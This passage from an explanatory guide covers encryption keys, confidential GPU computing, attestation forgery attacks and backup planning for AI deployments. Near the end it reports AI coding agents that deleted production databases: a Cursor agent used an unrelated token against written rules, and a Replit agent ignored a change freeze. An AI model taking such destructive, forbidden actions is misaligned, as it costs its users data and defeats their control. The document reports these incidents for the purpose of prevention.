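| Customer-held | The customer | The customer; the provider has at most ciphertext |

A provider that stores its users' encryption keys can give them to law enforcement. In early 2025 the FBI served Microsoft with a warrant in a fraud investigation in Guam. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*, Microsoft handed over recovery keys it had stored in its cloud for three laptops encrypted with BitLocker, its disk encryption for Windows. Microsoft receives about 20 requests for BitLocker keys a year, and often can't help because the user never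 uploaded a key.

Customer-managed keys let the customer cut off the provider's access later, but until then the provider can still read the data. OpenAI never sees the customer's master key, yet it can have data keys unwrapped whenever it needs to read a stored conversation. If the customer withdraws permission, OpenAI loses access within about an hour, once the data keys in its memory expire. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes a similar delay. Anthropic's version leaves some kinds of data under Anthropic's own key. It covers other data only if it was written after the customer's key took effect, so a customer who needs the fullest coverage should set up the key before anyone uses the service.

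A customer-held key is harder to combine with a hosted model, because the provider has to read a prompt to answer it. The key can still protect data stored afterwards. In 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its strongest models, starting with Fable 5, to detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. Many customers in regulated industries objected. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a system that kept the data on the customer's infrastructure, or at OpenAI under the customer's keys, and sent OpenAI only a narrow safety signal.

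Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes logs that can stay in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse a rolling window of the logged traffic, and any warnings go to the customer's staff. Cohere, another model company, goes further by generating keys inside protected hardware and, according to its *Encryption & Key Management*, never has access to them.

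### Encrypting one tensor at a time

When a company sends its model to customers, the file ends up on machines the company doesn't control. Model files usually use the Safetensors format. A readable header lists the name, shape and position of each tensor, which is a table of weights for one part of the model, and the weights follow the header. Programs can use the header to load only the tensors they need, but not if the company encrypts the whole file as a single unit.

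*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, December 2025) proposed encrypting each tensor with its own data key. A master key encrypts the data keys, and the header stores the encrypted keys with the IVs and authentication tags. The encrypted tensors are as long as the originals, so their positions don't change. The program decrypts each tensor when it is first used. Encrypting Qwen3-32B, an open model with 707 tensors, added 178 KB to a file of about 65 GB.

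The header also contains two sets of access policies. The program that loads the model checks one set on the customer's machine, such as whether the device is approved. A remote key service checks the other set before it releases the master key. A dishonest customer who controls the machine could replace the loading program with one that skips the local checks, so only the remote checks offer much protection, and only until the customer has the master key.

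A digital signature protects the header against changes, but the loading program uses the header itself to find the key that checks the signature. A forger could change the header, sign it again and point to their own key, so the program must also check that the signing key belongs to the publisher. The format can include certificates to prove this.

Encrypting a model file makes it much slower to load. In vLLM, a popular inference server, Zhu and colleagues loaded Qwen3-32B in 7.6 seconds from an ordinary file and 111.9 seconds from an encrypted one. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the times were 21.2 and 107.7 seconds. Once the model was in GPU memory, vLLM produced text at almost the same speed whichever file it had loaded.

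Most of the delay comes from steps other than decryption. A tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.41 seconds to load, of which decryption took 0.055. The rest was spent mainly on copying data in memory and converting it for Python. At that rate, decrypting the whole model takes about 12 seconds, and better software could remove much of the remaining delay. No hard disk can read 65 GB in 7.6 seconds, so the test server had probably kept the ordinary file in its 512 GB of main memory from an earlier run. This makes the ordinary file look faster by comparison than it would after a restart, when reading the disk would take up more of the time in both cases.

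A company can save time by encrypting only some of the tensors. Zhu and colleagues suggest encrypting the private or fine-tuned ones, which makes sense if the rest come from a model that anyone can download. It is riskier for a fully private model, because they measured the time saved but not what a thief could do with the unencrypted tensors. Their design protects the model from someone who has the file but not the keys. It relies on the key service being trustworthy, and it leaves decrypted tensors in main memory, where an intruder with root access can read them.

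### Deleting data by destroying its key

When a user asks a company to delete their conversations, copies may remain in dozens of backups. Editing them all is slow, and impossible if the backups are immutable. If the company has encrypted each user's data with a separate key, it can destroy that key instead. For a million users, the keys are small:

1,000,000 × 32 bytes = 32 MB

Wrapping each user's key with AES-GCM adds a 12-byte IV and a 16-byte tag, which brings the table of keys to 60 MB. If the company destroys a user's entry in this table, that user's conversations become unreadable in every backup, including tapes stored on another continent.

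These should be data keys rather than master keys. In 2024 AWS charged $3 a month for a master key with two or more rotations, so a million would cost $3 million a month. But AWS doesn't track data keys, so the company has to make sure it erases them, including any traces like those Chakraborttii and colleagues found with SQLite. Rotating the master key doesn't help with deletion, because AWS keeps all the old versions until the customer deletes the whole key.

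The company also needs backups of the key table, but restoring an old one brings back keys that have since been destroyed. The latest copy contains every key still in use, so the company doesn't need to keep old copies for as long as it keeps the data. If it keeps them for 30 days, each key deletion becomes final after 30 days, including any accidental deletion that nobody has noticed by then.

Destroying a key has no effect on text that someone has already decrypted. A support engineer may have exported a conversation to a spreadsheet, or a logging program may have stored a second copy under another key. Embeddings also remain readable unless the company encrypted them with the user's key.

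Model weights are a more difficult case, because a model fine-tuned on users' conversations may be able to reproduce parts of them after the originals have become unreadable. When a business customer withdraws its key from OpenAI, it also loses access to the models it fine-tuned there, which solves the problem for a model trained on that customer's data alone. If a model was trained on thousands of users' conversations, the company can't destroy one user's share of the weights. It would have to go back to an earlier model or train again without that user's conversations.

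Courts can also forbid deletion. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. A company under such an order must not destroy the keys to the data it covers, but it can still delete other customers' data if that data is encrypted with separate keys. Providers' own policies also allow exceptions to deletion. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but longer if the law requires it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with a zero-retention agreement.

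### When the owner loses the key

Destroying an encryption key is a useful way to delete data because the data can't be read without it, but losing a key can also wipe out good data. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election and divided the key to the results among three trustees, all of whom had to take part in decryption. One trustee permanently lost his part, as Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Nobody could count the votes, and the IACR had to hold the election again.

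Customers who manage their own keys also risk losing access to their data permanently. Anthropic can't recover data after a customer deletes the key, and doesn't let customers replace a key once they have attached it. OpenAI doesn't offer a way to recover data with a new key. It advises customers to practise withdrawing a key in a separate test workspace, because withdrawing it in the real one permanently cuts off access to the existing data.

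The usual protection against losing a key is escrow, which means leaving a spare copy with someone trusted. The BitLocker keys in Microsoft's cloud were an example. They let people back into their own laptops after being locked out, but they also let the FBI in. An organisation can split the spare key so that no one person or company has all of it.

Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To split a secret number s so that any two of three people can recover it, a program picks a random number a and a prime number p larger than any possible s. It then computes three shares:

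f(x) = s + a·x (mod p), for x = 1, 2 and 3

"Mod p" means the remainder after division by p. The three shares are points on a line, and s is the value of the line at x = 0. Two points determine the line, but one point fits every possible s equally well. For example, with p = 17, s = 11 and a = 5, the shares are 16, 4 and 9. The first two people can recover s by computing 2 × 16 − 4 = 28 and taking the remainder after division by 17, which is 11. For a 32-byte key, the prime has to be larger than 2^256.

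After the failed election, the IACR decided to require only two of its three trustees, heise online's *WTF* reported. Suppose each trustee independently has a 5% chance of losing their part of the key. If all three parts are needed, the chance of losing the results is 14%. If two are enough, the chance falls to 0.7%, but two dishonest trustees can then read the votes without the third.

An organisation can't split a master key that never leaves a hardware security module. It can instead wrap each important data key a second time, with a recovery key that it generated elsewhere and divided among several people. Each extra copy is 60 bytes. The organisation should use the recovery key in its restore drills. When it deletes data by destroying a key, it also has to destroy the second wrapped copy.

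## Can data stay encrypted while a model runs?

Once a server has decrypted the weights, anyone who controls the machine can read them, including the cloud company if the server is rented. Confidential computing is a hardware feature meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts a program's memory with a key that the cloud company never has, and blocks the rest of the machine, including its main operating system, from reading that memory.

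The chips still have to decrypt the data to compute on it, because homomorphic encryption, which would avoid this, is too slow for a live chat. *OTRO* (2026) describes confidential hardware as the most practical choice today, and lists Meta, Microsoft and Google among the companies building inference services on it.

### Model owner, data owner and service provider

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume three parties, none of which trusts the others. The model owner doesn't want anyone to copy the weights. The data owner sends the prompts and doesn't want anyone else to read them or the answers. The service provider owns the machines and wants to assure the other two that it can't see the weights, prompts or answers.

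Suppose the insurance company from the earlier example now uses an AI company's private model on a cloud company's servers. The insurer is the data owner, the AI company is the model owner and the cloud company is the service provider. If the insurer ran a published model on rented servers instead, the weights would already be public and only the prompts would need protection.

### The protected virtual machine and its GPU

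Intel's version of the technology for server processors is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary software can run inside it. A circuit in the processor uses a temporary key, different for each protected machine, to encrypt data on its way to the memory modules and decrypt it on the way back. Anything the virtual machine sends to a disk or a network leaves this protection, so software inside the machine has to encrypt it first.

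NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its GPUs with the H100. It works only with a protected virtual machine on the main processor. NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the design by tracing what the drivers do. According to Gu and colleagues, data in the GPU's memory is plaintext, and a firewall in the GPU keeps the host computer from reading it. Some other accounts, including *C8s* (2026), describe this memory as encrypted. The memory sits in the same package as the GPU's processor, so an attacker who tried to tap the wires between them would probably destroy the chip.

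To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions of the interface through which a host controls an H100. About 8% of them returned data in normal mode, but only 1,042 (0.02%) did in confidential mode. No public document explains what those 1,042 positions are for.

Data travels between the main processor and the GPU over PCIe, a connection the service provider could tap. The virtual machine therefore encrypts the data with AES-GCM and puts it in a shared staging area in main memory. The GPU copies it, checks the authentication tag and decrypts it. The two chips agree on a secret at start-up and derive separate keys from it for different directions and purposes (44 keys on an H100). Each channel counts its messages, so the tag check fails if someone resends an old message.

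This protects the contents of commands to the GPU, but leaves most of the information about them readable. The host can see when the driver issues a command, and might be able to repeat or drop one. Large transfers also take measurably longer than small ones, which reveals their size. These leaks don't include the text of any prompt. But Gu and colleagues couldn't assess the data path of NVIDIA's programming platform, CUDA, because much of its code is secret.

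When a model is too large for one GPU, intermediate results also travel between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's own fast connection. The newer B200 can encrypt this traffic. *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that the H100 doesn't encrypt it in Protected PCIe, a mode for several GPUs. According to a reply in the thread, equipment for tapping NVLink is hard to get. The 140 GB model from the earlier sections needs two H100s, so its owner would be relying on that difficulty to protect the traffic.

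### Checking the machine before sending it anything

A remote customer can't see whether a server has these protections switched on, so the hardware provides evidence through a process called attestation. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads and signs a report containing the hash. Certificates link the signing key to the processor's manufacturer.

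The GPU produces its own report, which software in the virtual machine checks. Each GPU has a unique secret, fixed during manufacture, and derives its signing key from this secret and its firmware. The software follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case a compromised driver supplies a false one. It checks with NVIDIA that no certificate has been revoked, then compares the hashes in the report with the values NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver. The check fails if any hash doesn't match.

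The model owner can use these reports to decide which machines get the model. As with any envelope encryption, the weights lie in storage with a wrapped data key beside them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the virtual machine gets that key:

1. It creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and includes the public one in its attestation report.
2. It sends the report and the wrapped data key to the model owner's key management service.
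3. The service checks the signature and the hash. If they match an approved program, it unwraps the data key.
4. It encrypts the data key with the public key from the report and sends it back. Only the virtual machine has the private key that opens it.

A stolen password isn't enough to get the data key, because the key service releases the key only to an approved program. But the service's administrators can change that rule, so if the service belongs to the cloud company that hosts the model, the model owner must still trust that company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest running the key service either on the model owner's own machine or inside the protected virtual machine. Both options are harder to build, and RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require the second. For a particularly dangerous model, the owner can also keep the key service offline except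 when a server needs to load the weights.

The list of approved programs needs upkeep. If the model owner replaces the serving program to fix a security hole, the key service must stop accepting the old version's hash. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, pass the check, receive the key and then use the hole.

Attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct" (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). A version of Ollama with the Bleeding Llama flaw would pass every check and still send its memory to an outsider. A program that deliberately logs prompts would also pass. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all three parties to be able to read the source code. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces the same file, so that each party can build the program and compare hashes. If only the AI company builds it, the insurer can't tell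 whether the company added anything.

### The clerk's question, encrypted

Before the clerk asks anything, the cloud company starts the virtual machine, which checks its GPU, obtains the key and loads the weights. The insurer's assistant then handles the question about the burst pipe like this:

1. The assistant finds the relevant passages of the policy in the insurer's own vector database.
2. It requests the virtual machine's attestation report, checks it and takes the public key from it.
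3. It encrypts the question and the passages so that only the virtual machine can open them. The cloud company's gateway passes on the ciphertext.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt, converts it into tokens and encrypts them again for the GPU.
5. The GPU decrypts the tokens and computes the answer. The KV cache stays in its protected memory.
6. The answer returns to the virtual machine over the encrypted link, and from there to the insurer, encrypted again.

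A gateway that ends the encrypted connection, like the one in Intel's platform, would defeat step 3. The answer cache and the traces also depend on a gateway that can read prompts, so the operator has to move both into the protected machine or give them up. If the cloud company decrypts prompts at the gateway, the design can still hide them from the model owner but not from the cloud company.

The insurer's own database and logs are as exposed as before. The hardware also can't guarantee that the service keeps running, because whoever controls the host can switch off the virtual machine at any time.

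### How much speed it costs

The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They used one server with eight B200s and Intel's TDX, and ran each test twice on the same GPUs and disks, once with confidential mode on and once with it off. They restarted the server between runs because an earlier test without restarts had shown a 16% performance loss when the real loss was 2%.

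| Test | Loss in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model, patched software | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model and software | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
| One GPU, standard release of the inference server SGLang | 34 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 16-bit numbers | 10 to 13% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 8-bit numbers | Each step takes 24% longer |

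The calculations themselves run at almost full speed. The delay comes from communication, starting with the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. Each command takes 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, because it passes through an encrypted control channel. The difference is small until a program sends many commands. The standard version of vLLM sends about 185 to produce the next token for a batch of eight requests:

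185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The measured time per step rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, so the server produced a third fewer tokens per second. With all eight GPUs in the protected group, the extra time per command rose to about 31 microseconds.

Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording the series of commands once and then starting it with a single command. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long without a recording and 4% longer with one.

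SGLang's large loss has a different cause. It normally copies each new token back to main memory while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode the copy blocks other work, and in one test GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. Asad and Grunseid applied patches that move the copying to a separate worker, which removed almost all of the loss on one GPU. The standard releases they tested did not include these patches, so an operator who switches on confidential mode without them can expect to lose about a third of the server's output.

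Patches can't remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. The speed of one common kind of exchange between GPUs fell from 185 to 156 GB per second. Asad and Grunseid give this as a 10% loss, but their own figures work out at 16%. Training loses more speed than inference because its GPUs exchange data constantly. During inference, most of the exchange that GPUs have to wait for happens while the model reads the prompt, so the percentage loss is smaller when the answer is longer. With prompts of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. The clerk's question combines pages of policy with a two-sentence answer, so it loses a larger share of its speed.

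Moving data on and off the GPU is also slow. The encrypted path carried about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 in normal mode. At those speeds, loading 140 GB of weights would take between 14 and 40 seconds instead of 3. The weights load only at start-up, but moving a 42 GB KV cache to main memory and back would take at least 4 seconds each way, so confidential servers should keep the cache on the GPU.

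Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in reporting low figures. Their paired design and the unflattering results they also report make the figures more believable. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection holds or measure how long attestation takes.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, got worse results on a single H100 rented from Google. They report that total output was 17.7% lower for Mistral-7B and 21.1% lower for Qwen3-30B-A3B. But they divided the difference by the confidential result, whereas Asad and Grunseid divided by the normal one. On the same basis as the B200 figures, Mistral's loss is:

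(1,458.65 − 1,239.26) ÷ 1,458.65 tokens per second = 15.0%

For Qwen it is 17.5%. These losses lie between the patched and unpatched B200 results, and unpatched software may well explain most of the gap. The GPU, models and load also differed, and Wang and colleagues did not measure where the time went, so the cause is a guess. Users would notice the delay before the first token, which grew by 22% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen.

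*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites an earlier study that found a loss below 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. That makes sense if the overhead per command is fixed, since a larger model does more calculation for each command. A fixed overhead would also explain why Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more than Mistral despite being larger. It uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it does less calculation than Mistral.

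Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point. They also found that Qwen stopped gaining speed at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, and at 40 in normal mode. A team that tests its server only under light load could miss this difference.

### Forging the evidence for under $1,000

None of these benchmarks tests whether the protection works. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could defeat it. They built a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. It cost less than $1,000, using parts from second-hand marketplaces, while earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. An attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the company running the server already has.

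The weakness is in how server processors encrypt memory. They use AES-XTS, which is also used for disks, or a close variant, with the memory address in place of the sector number. This encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. A device on the memory connection can record that ciphertext as it changes millions of times. If a program writes only "yes" or "no" to one address, an eavesdropper sees just two ciphertexts there, and identifying one of them reveals every value written.

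Chuang and colleagues stole the key behind Intel's attestation reports by eavesdropping on encrypted memory traffic. To sign a report, the processor works through a secret number a few bits at a time, reading one entry from a small table in memory for each group of bits. An eavesdropper can't read the entries but can recognise them by their ciphertext, and their order reveals the secret number. The researchers needed to observe only one signature to recover the key. The machine was fully updated and passed Intel's trust checks.

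With this key, an attacker can sign a report that identifies any computer as a protected Intel machine. A customer who checks the report will then send prompts to an unprotected server. A model owner's key service will also accept the report and release the key to the weights.

According to Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a GPU's report isn't tied to the virtual machine that uses the GPU. The researchers could therefore present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own, without stealing a key from NVIDIA. They then ran a language model application without protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's check. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but a device on the memory connection bypasses that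 software.

Two similar attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, had appeared a month earlier, both on older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through the wrong one. Intel recommends using an integrity-checking mode on its newer processors to counter this kind of attack. Attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys.

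An update can't fix the memory encryption because it is built into the chip. Intel's earlier technology for personal computers varied the ciphertext with every write, but covered at most 512 MB. The server version had to cover a terabyte, so Intel gave up the variation. The company told Goodin that fuller protection would significantly raise the cost of running servers. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. Programmers can protect small secrets by storing each 8 bytes of data with a changing 8-byte counter, so that the ciphertext never repeats. This doubles the memory needed, so it is practical for keys but hardly for everything a virtual machine holds.

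### If the customer distrusts the data centre

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. *AMD SEV-SNP* argues that the attacks confirm the manufacturers were right to exclude physical access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that the technology is supposed to guard against physical access. Goodin found more than a dozen organisations whose public descriptions of the protection were confusing, misleading or false, so it is understandable that customers expect more than the manufacturers promise.

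How well confidential computing protects the insurer depends on whom the insurer distrusts. It is a strong defence against an intruder who has taken control of the host through the network, and against a cloud administrator who does not physically tamper with the server. It is weak against a technician who can open the server and also controls its software, or a cloud company that decides to spy on its customers. Goodin adds that a government might be able to order a provider to attack its own machines.

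A forged report is a danger even to a customer who trusts the large cloud companies, because the prompt may be going to some other machine entirely. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user can't tell a reputable facility from "an attacker's basement". Several schemes now try to prove who runs a machine:

- AMD can give a registered cloud provider its own signing key, so that a report shows which provider the machine belongs to. This works only for AMD's processors and is meant for cloud companies.
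- Intel's scheme, which Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, set out in a July draft, lets an owner sign a statement that a specific Intel machine belongs to it.
- Sakurai's own proposal does the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The owner signs each processor's unique identifier, and the customer compares it with the one in the attestation report. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds.
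- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Members may inspect a machine in person, and a majority has to approve each entry.

An attacker can't get around Sakurai's check with a key stolen from a processor in a basement, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that processor's identifier. Model owners can likewise have their key service release the weights only to processors on a list.

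All of these schemes rely on the named organisation to guard its building and its staff. An insurer that trusts Google's data centres but worries about intruders and forged reports can reasonably combine one of these schemes with confidential computing. If the insurer doesn't trust the operator with physical access, it gets little protection from either and should run the model on servers in a building it controls.

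## What should be backed up, and where?

An insurer that runs its model in its own building no longer depends on a cloud company's technicians, but one fire could destroy everything stored there. It needs copies elsewhere to recover from a fire or a mistaken deletion. It also has to decide beforehand how much recent work it can accept losing and how long its staff can wait for the system to be restored.

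### Setting recovery objectives

The recovery point objective is the most recent work, measured in time, that an organisation accepts losing. The recovery time objective is the longest outage that it accepts before service returns. Suppose the insurer's staff ask the assistant 20,000 questions in a ten-hour working day. With a nightly backup, a failure late in the evening could wipe out all 20,000 conversations. A recovery point objective of five minutes limits the loss to:

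20,000 ÷ 600 minutes × 5 minutes ≈ 167 conversations

The two objectives can differ widely for the same system. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan from South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), sorts government systems into four classes. The resident register and similar systems must be running again within an hour and lose no data. Essential public services get 3 to 12 hours, and internal systems such as budgeting get one to five days, but both may lose only minutes of data. The plan also cites a Korean financial rule that gives insurers 24 hours to restore their core operations.

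For the insurer's assistant, these objectives would be reasonable:

| Item | Assumed size | Recovery point | Recovery time | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and configuration | Under 1 GB | Last approved change | 1 hour | Copy after every change |
| Fine-tuned weights | 140 GB | Last approved version | 4 hours | Copy once per version |
| Vector index | 6 GB | 1 week | 4 hours | Copy weekly, then re-embed newer documents |
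| Conversation database | 50 GB | 5 minutes | 24 hours | Copy continuously |
| Audit logs | 100 GB | Under a minute | 3 days | Copy each entry as it arrives |

The prompts in the first row are the insurer's standing instructions to the model. They and the configuration are restored first because nothing else starts correctly without them. Old conversations can be restored a day later, since the assistant can answer new questions with an empty database. Audit logs, which record who used or changed the system, can also wait, but investigators need the entries from the last minute before an incident, which an intruder would most like to delete.

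### When rebuilding is cheaper

The vector index is the best candidate for rebuilding, because the insurer still has the policies it was built from. If the embedding model handles 200 passages a second, a million passages take about 83 minutes, which fits within the four hours. Restoring the 6 GB index from a backup over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second takes less than a minute, but it also brings back the embeddings of any documents deleted since the backup was made, so the insurer has to delete those again.

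Rebuilding the index also requires the same embedding model and the same rules for splitting documents into passages. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the insurer has to re-embed everything with a new one, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable. Weekly copies of the index cost little and protect against having to do this, but the insurer still needs the old model to embed new questions before searching the old index.

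Rebuilding fine-tuned weights rarely makes sense. Suppose the original training took eight GPUs for a day, at $3 per GPU-hour, and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month:

8 × 24 × $3 = $576 to train again

140 × $0.02 = $2.80 a month to keep a copy

At these prices, storing the copy for 17 years would cost as much as retraining the model once. Someone would also have to test and approve the retrained model. If the fine-tuning produced only an adapter, the insurer should also back up the open model it was trained on.

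Nobody can rebuild conversations or audit logs.

### Backups, replicas and snapshots

A full backup copies everything, while an incremental backup copies only what has changed since the previous backup. If the insurer's conversation database grows by 0.2 GB a day, 28 daily full backups take up 1,400 GB, while four weekly full backups with daily incremental ones in between take up about 205 GB. To restore the database under the second schedule, the insurer loads the last full backup and applies up to six incremental ones in order. If one of these is damaged, the insurer can't safely apply the later ones. Incremental backups save little space on model weights, because a newly trained model is usually a whole new file.

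A snapshot is quick to make because it can share unchanged data with the live disk, but that often ties it to the same storage system. Databases can also use point-in-time recovery. The database writes each change to a log, and a second program continuously copies the log elsewhere. An operator can load an old backup and replay the log until just before the mistake. The insurer can meet its five-minute objective this way.

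How long to keep backups depends on how late people notice damage. The hosting company Railway offers daily, weekly and monthly backups, which it keeps for 6, 27 and 89 days respectively (Railway, *Backups*). If the insurer uses all three schedules and notices a fault after ten days, every remaining daily copy contains it. The newest clean copy is a weekly one, which may be up to seven days older than the fault.

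Replication keeps a second copy of the data up to date, often within seconds, so if one machine fails, another can take over with almost no loss. But replication also copies every mistake. UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, had replication at Google Cloud in 2024. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google staff had left one field blank when they set up the fund's private cloud. The system treated the blank as a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the year ended, without warning UniSuper.

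iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted* reports UniSuper's statement that the deletion affected both of the geographies it used, while Google describes two zones within one region. Either way, a single deletion removed both copies. Google says backups in its separate storage service survived and helped with the recovery, so The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) probably overstates the case when it credits a backup with another provider as the only thing that saved the data. Although UniSuper had good backups, members couldn't use their online accounts for over two weeks, from 29 April to 15 May.

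### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Railway hosted the database. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. It used an API token, a kind of API key, from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also had permission to delete volumes.

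The agent sent Railway one request, which deleted the live database within nine seconds. The backups were deleted too, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The newest other copy was three months old.

PocketOS restored that copy and got its customers working again, but the bookings from the previous three months were missing. When people arrived to collect cars, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Customers who had joined recently were missing from the database, although the payment system was still charging them.

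More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* calls this a 30-hour outage, but Crane's post describes software that was running again by then with old data, while the recent data was still missing. Railway restored the missing data on the Sunday, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). PocketOS had waited about two days by then, though Railway's chief executive told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that the restoration took 30 minutes once he was in contact with Crane.

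Crane and Railway disagree about what went wrong. Crane says every Railway token has full power over the account, and that backups on the same volume as the data aren't real backups. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, though Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up page didn't make the choice clear. He also says Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Neither he nor Railway's chief executive makes clear which set Railway restored from.

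Abdelwahab and Crane both have a point about tokens. Abdelwahab describes limits on where a token works, while Crane wanted limits on what it can do. A token limited to the staging environment could not have touched the live database. But PocketOS needed this token to manage domains, presumably for the live service, and a token limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete that environment's volume. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion.

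Crane also points out that PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive commands. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which many reports called a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that language models generate such text from patterns, so the list is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The incident does confirm that written rules alone don't stop a program that holds a working token.

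Delayed deletion would have made the incident minor. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours before erasing them, but it immediately erased those deleted through its API. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so with the same delay on the API he could have reversed the deletion that afternoon. Railway has since added this delay to the API for both volumes and backups.

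The delay doesn't cover every way to destroy data. One customer, muckenhammer-create (2026), describes in *Production Data Loss* how they accidentally replaced a live database volume in May. The reply was that the 48 hours apply if someone deletes a volume, but not if they wipe it. Another customer, docrocket-mad (2026), describes deleting tables inside an otherwise intact database in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The first answer was that Railway could do nothing without backups the customer had made or switched on. The customer then asked about the disaster backups, believing that Railway had used them to recover PocketOS's data. A provider's emergency copies are worth asking for, but a customer can't plan a recovery time around them.

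A daily export to an account at another company would have covered all three cases, with at most a day of data lost. Railway recommends such exports alongside its snapshots and point-in-time recovery because customers can restore the exports anywhere.

In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent evidently could still change the database, so the freeze was no more binding than PocketOS's written rules. Giving the agent a separate, read-only login for the live data would have prevented the loss.

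### The fire in Daejeon

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a government data centre in the South Korean city of Daejeon. Workers were moving the batteries to the basement because keeping them next to the servers was a fire risk. The fire burned out one server room, and operators shut down the rest of the centre.

The room held G-Drive, where civil servants kept their working files. All 858 TB were lost, and there was no copy elsewhere. According to the interior ministry, quoted in Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*, G-Drive was "large-capacity, low-performance storage" and, unlike other systems, had no backup. The Ministry of Personnel Management reportedly kept all its work there. Final reports probably survived, because officials also filed documents for approval in another system.

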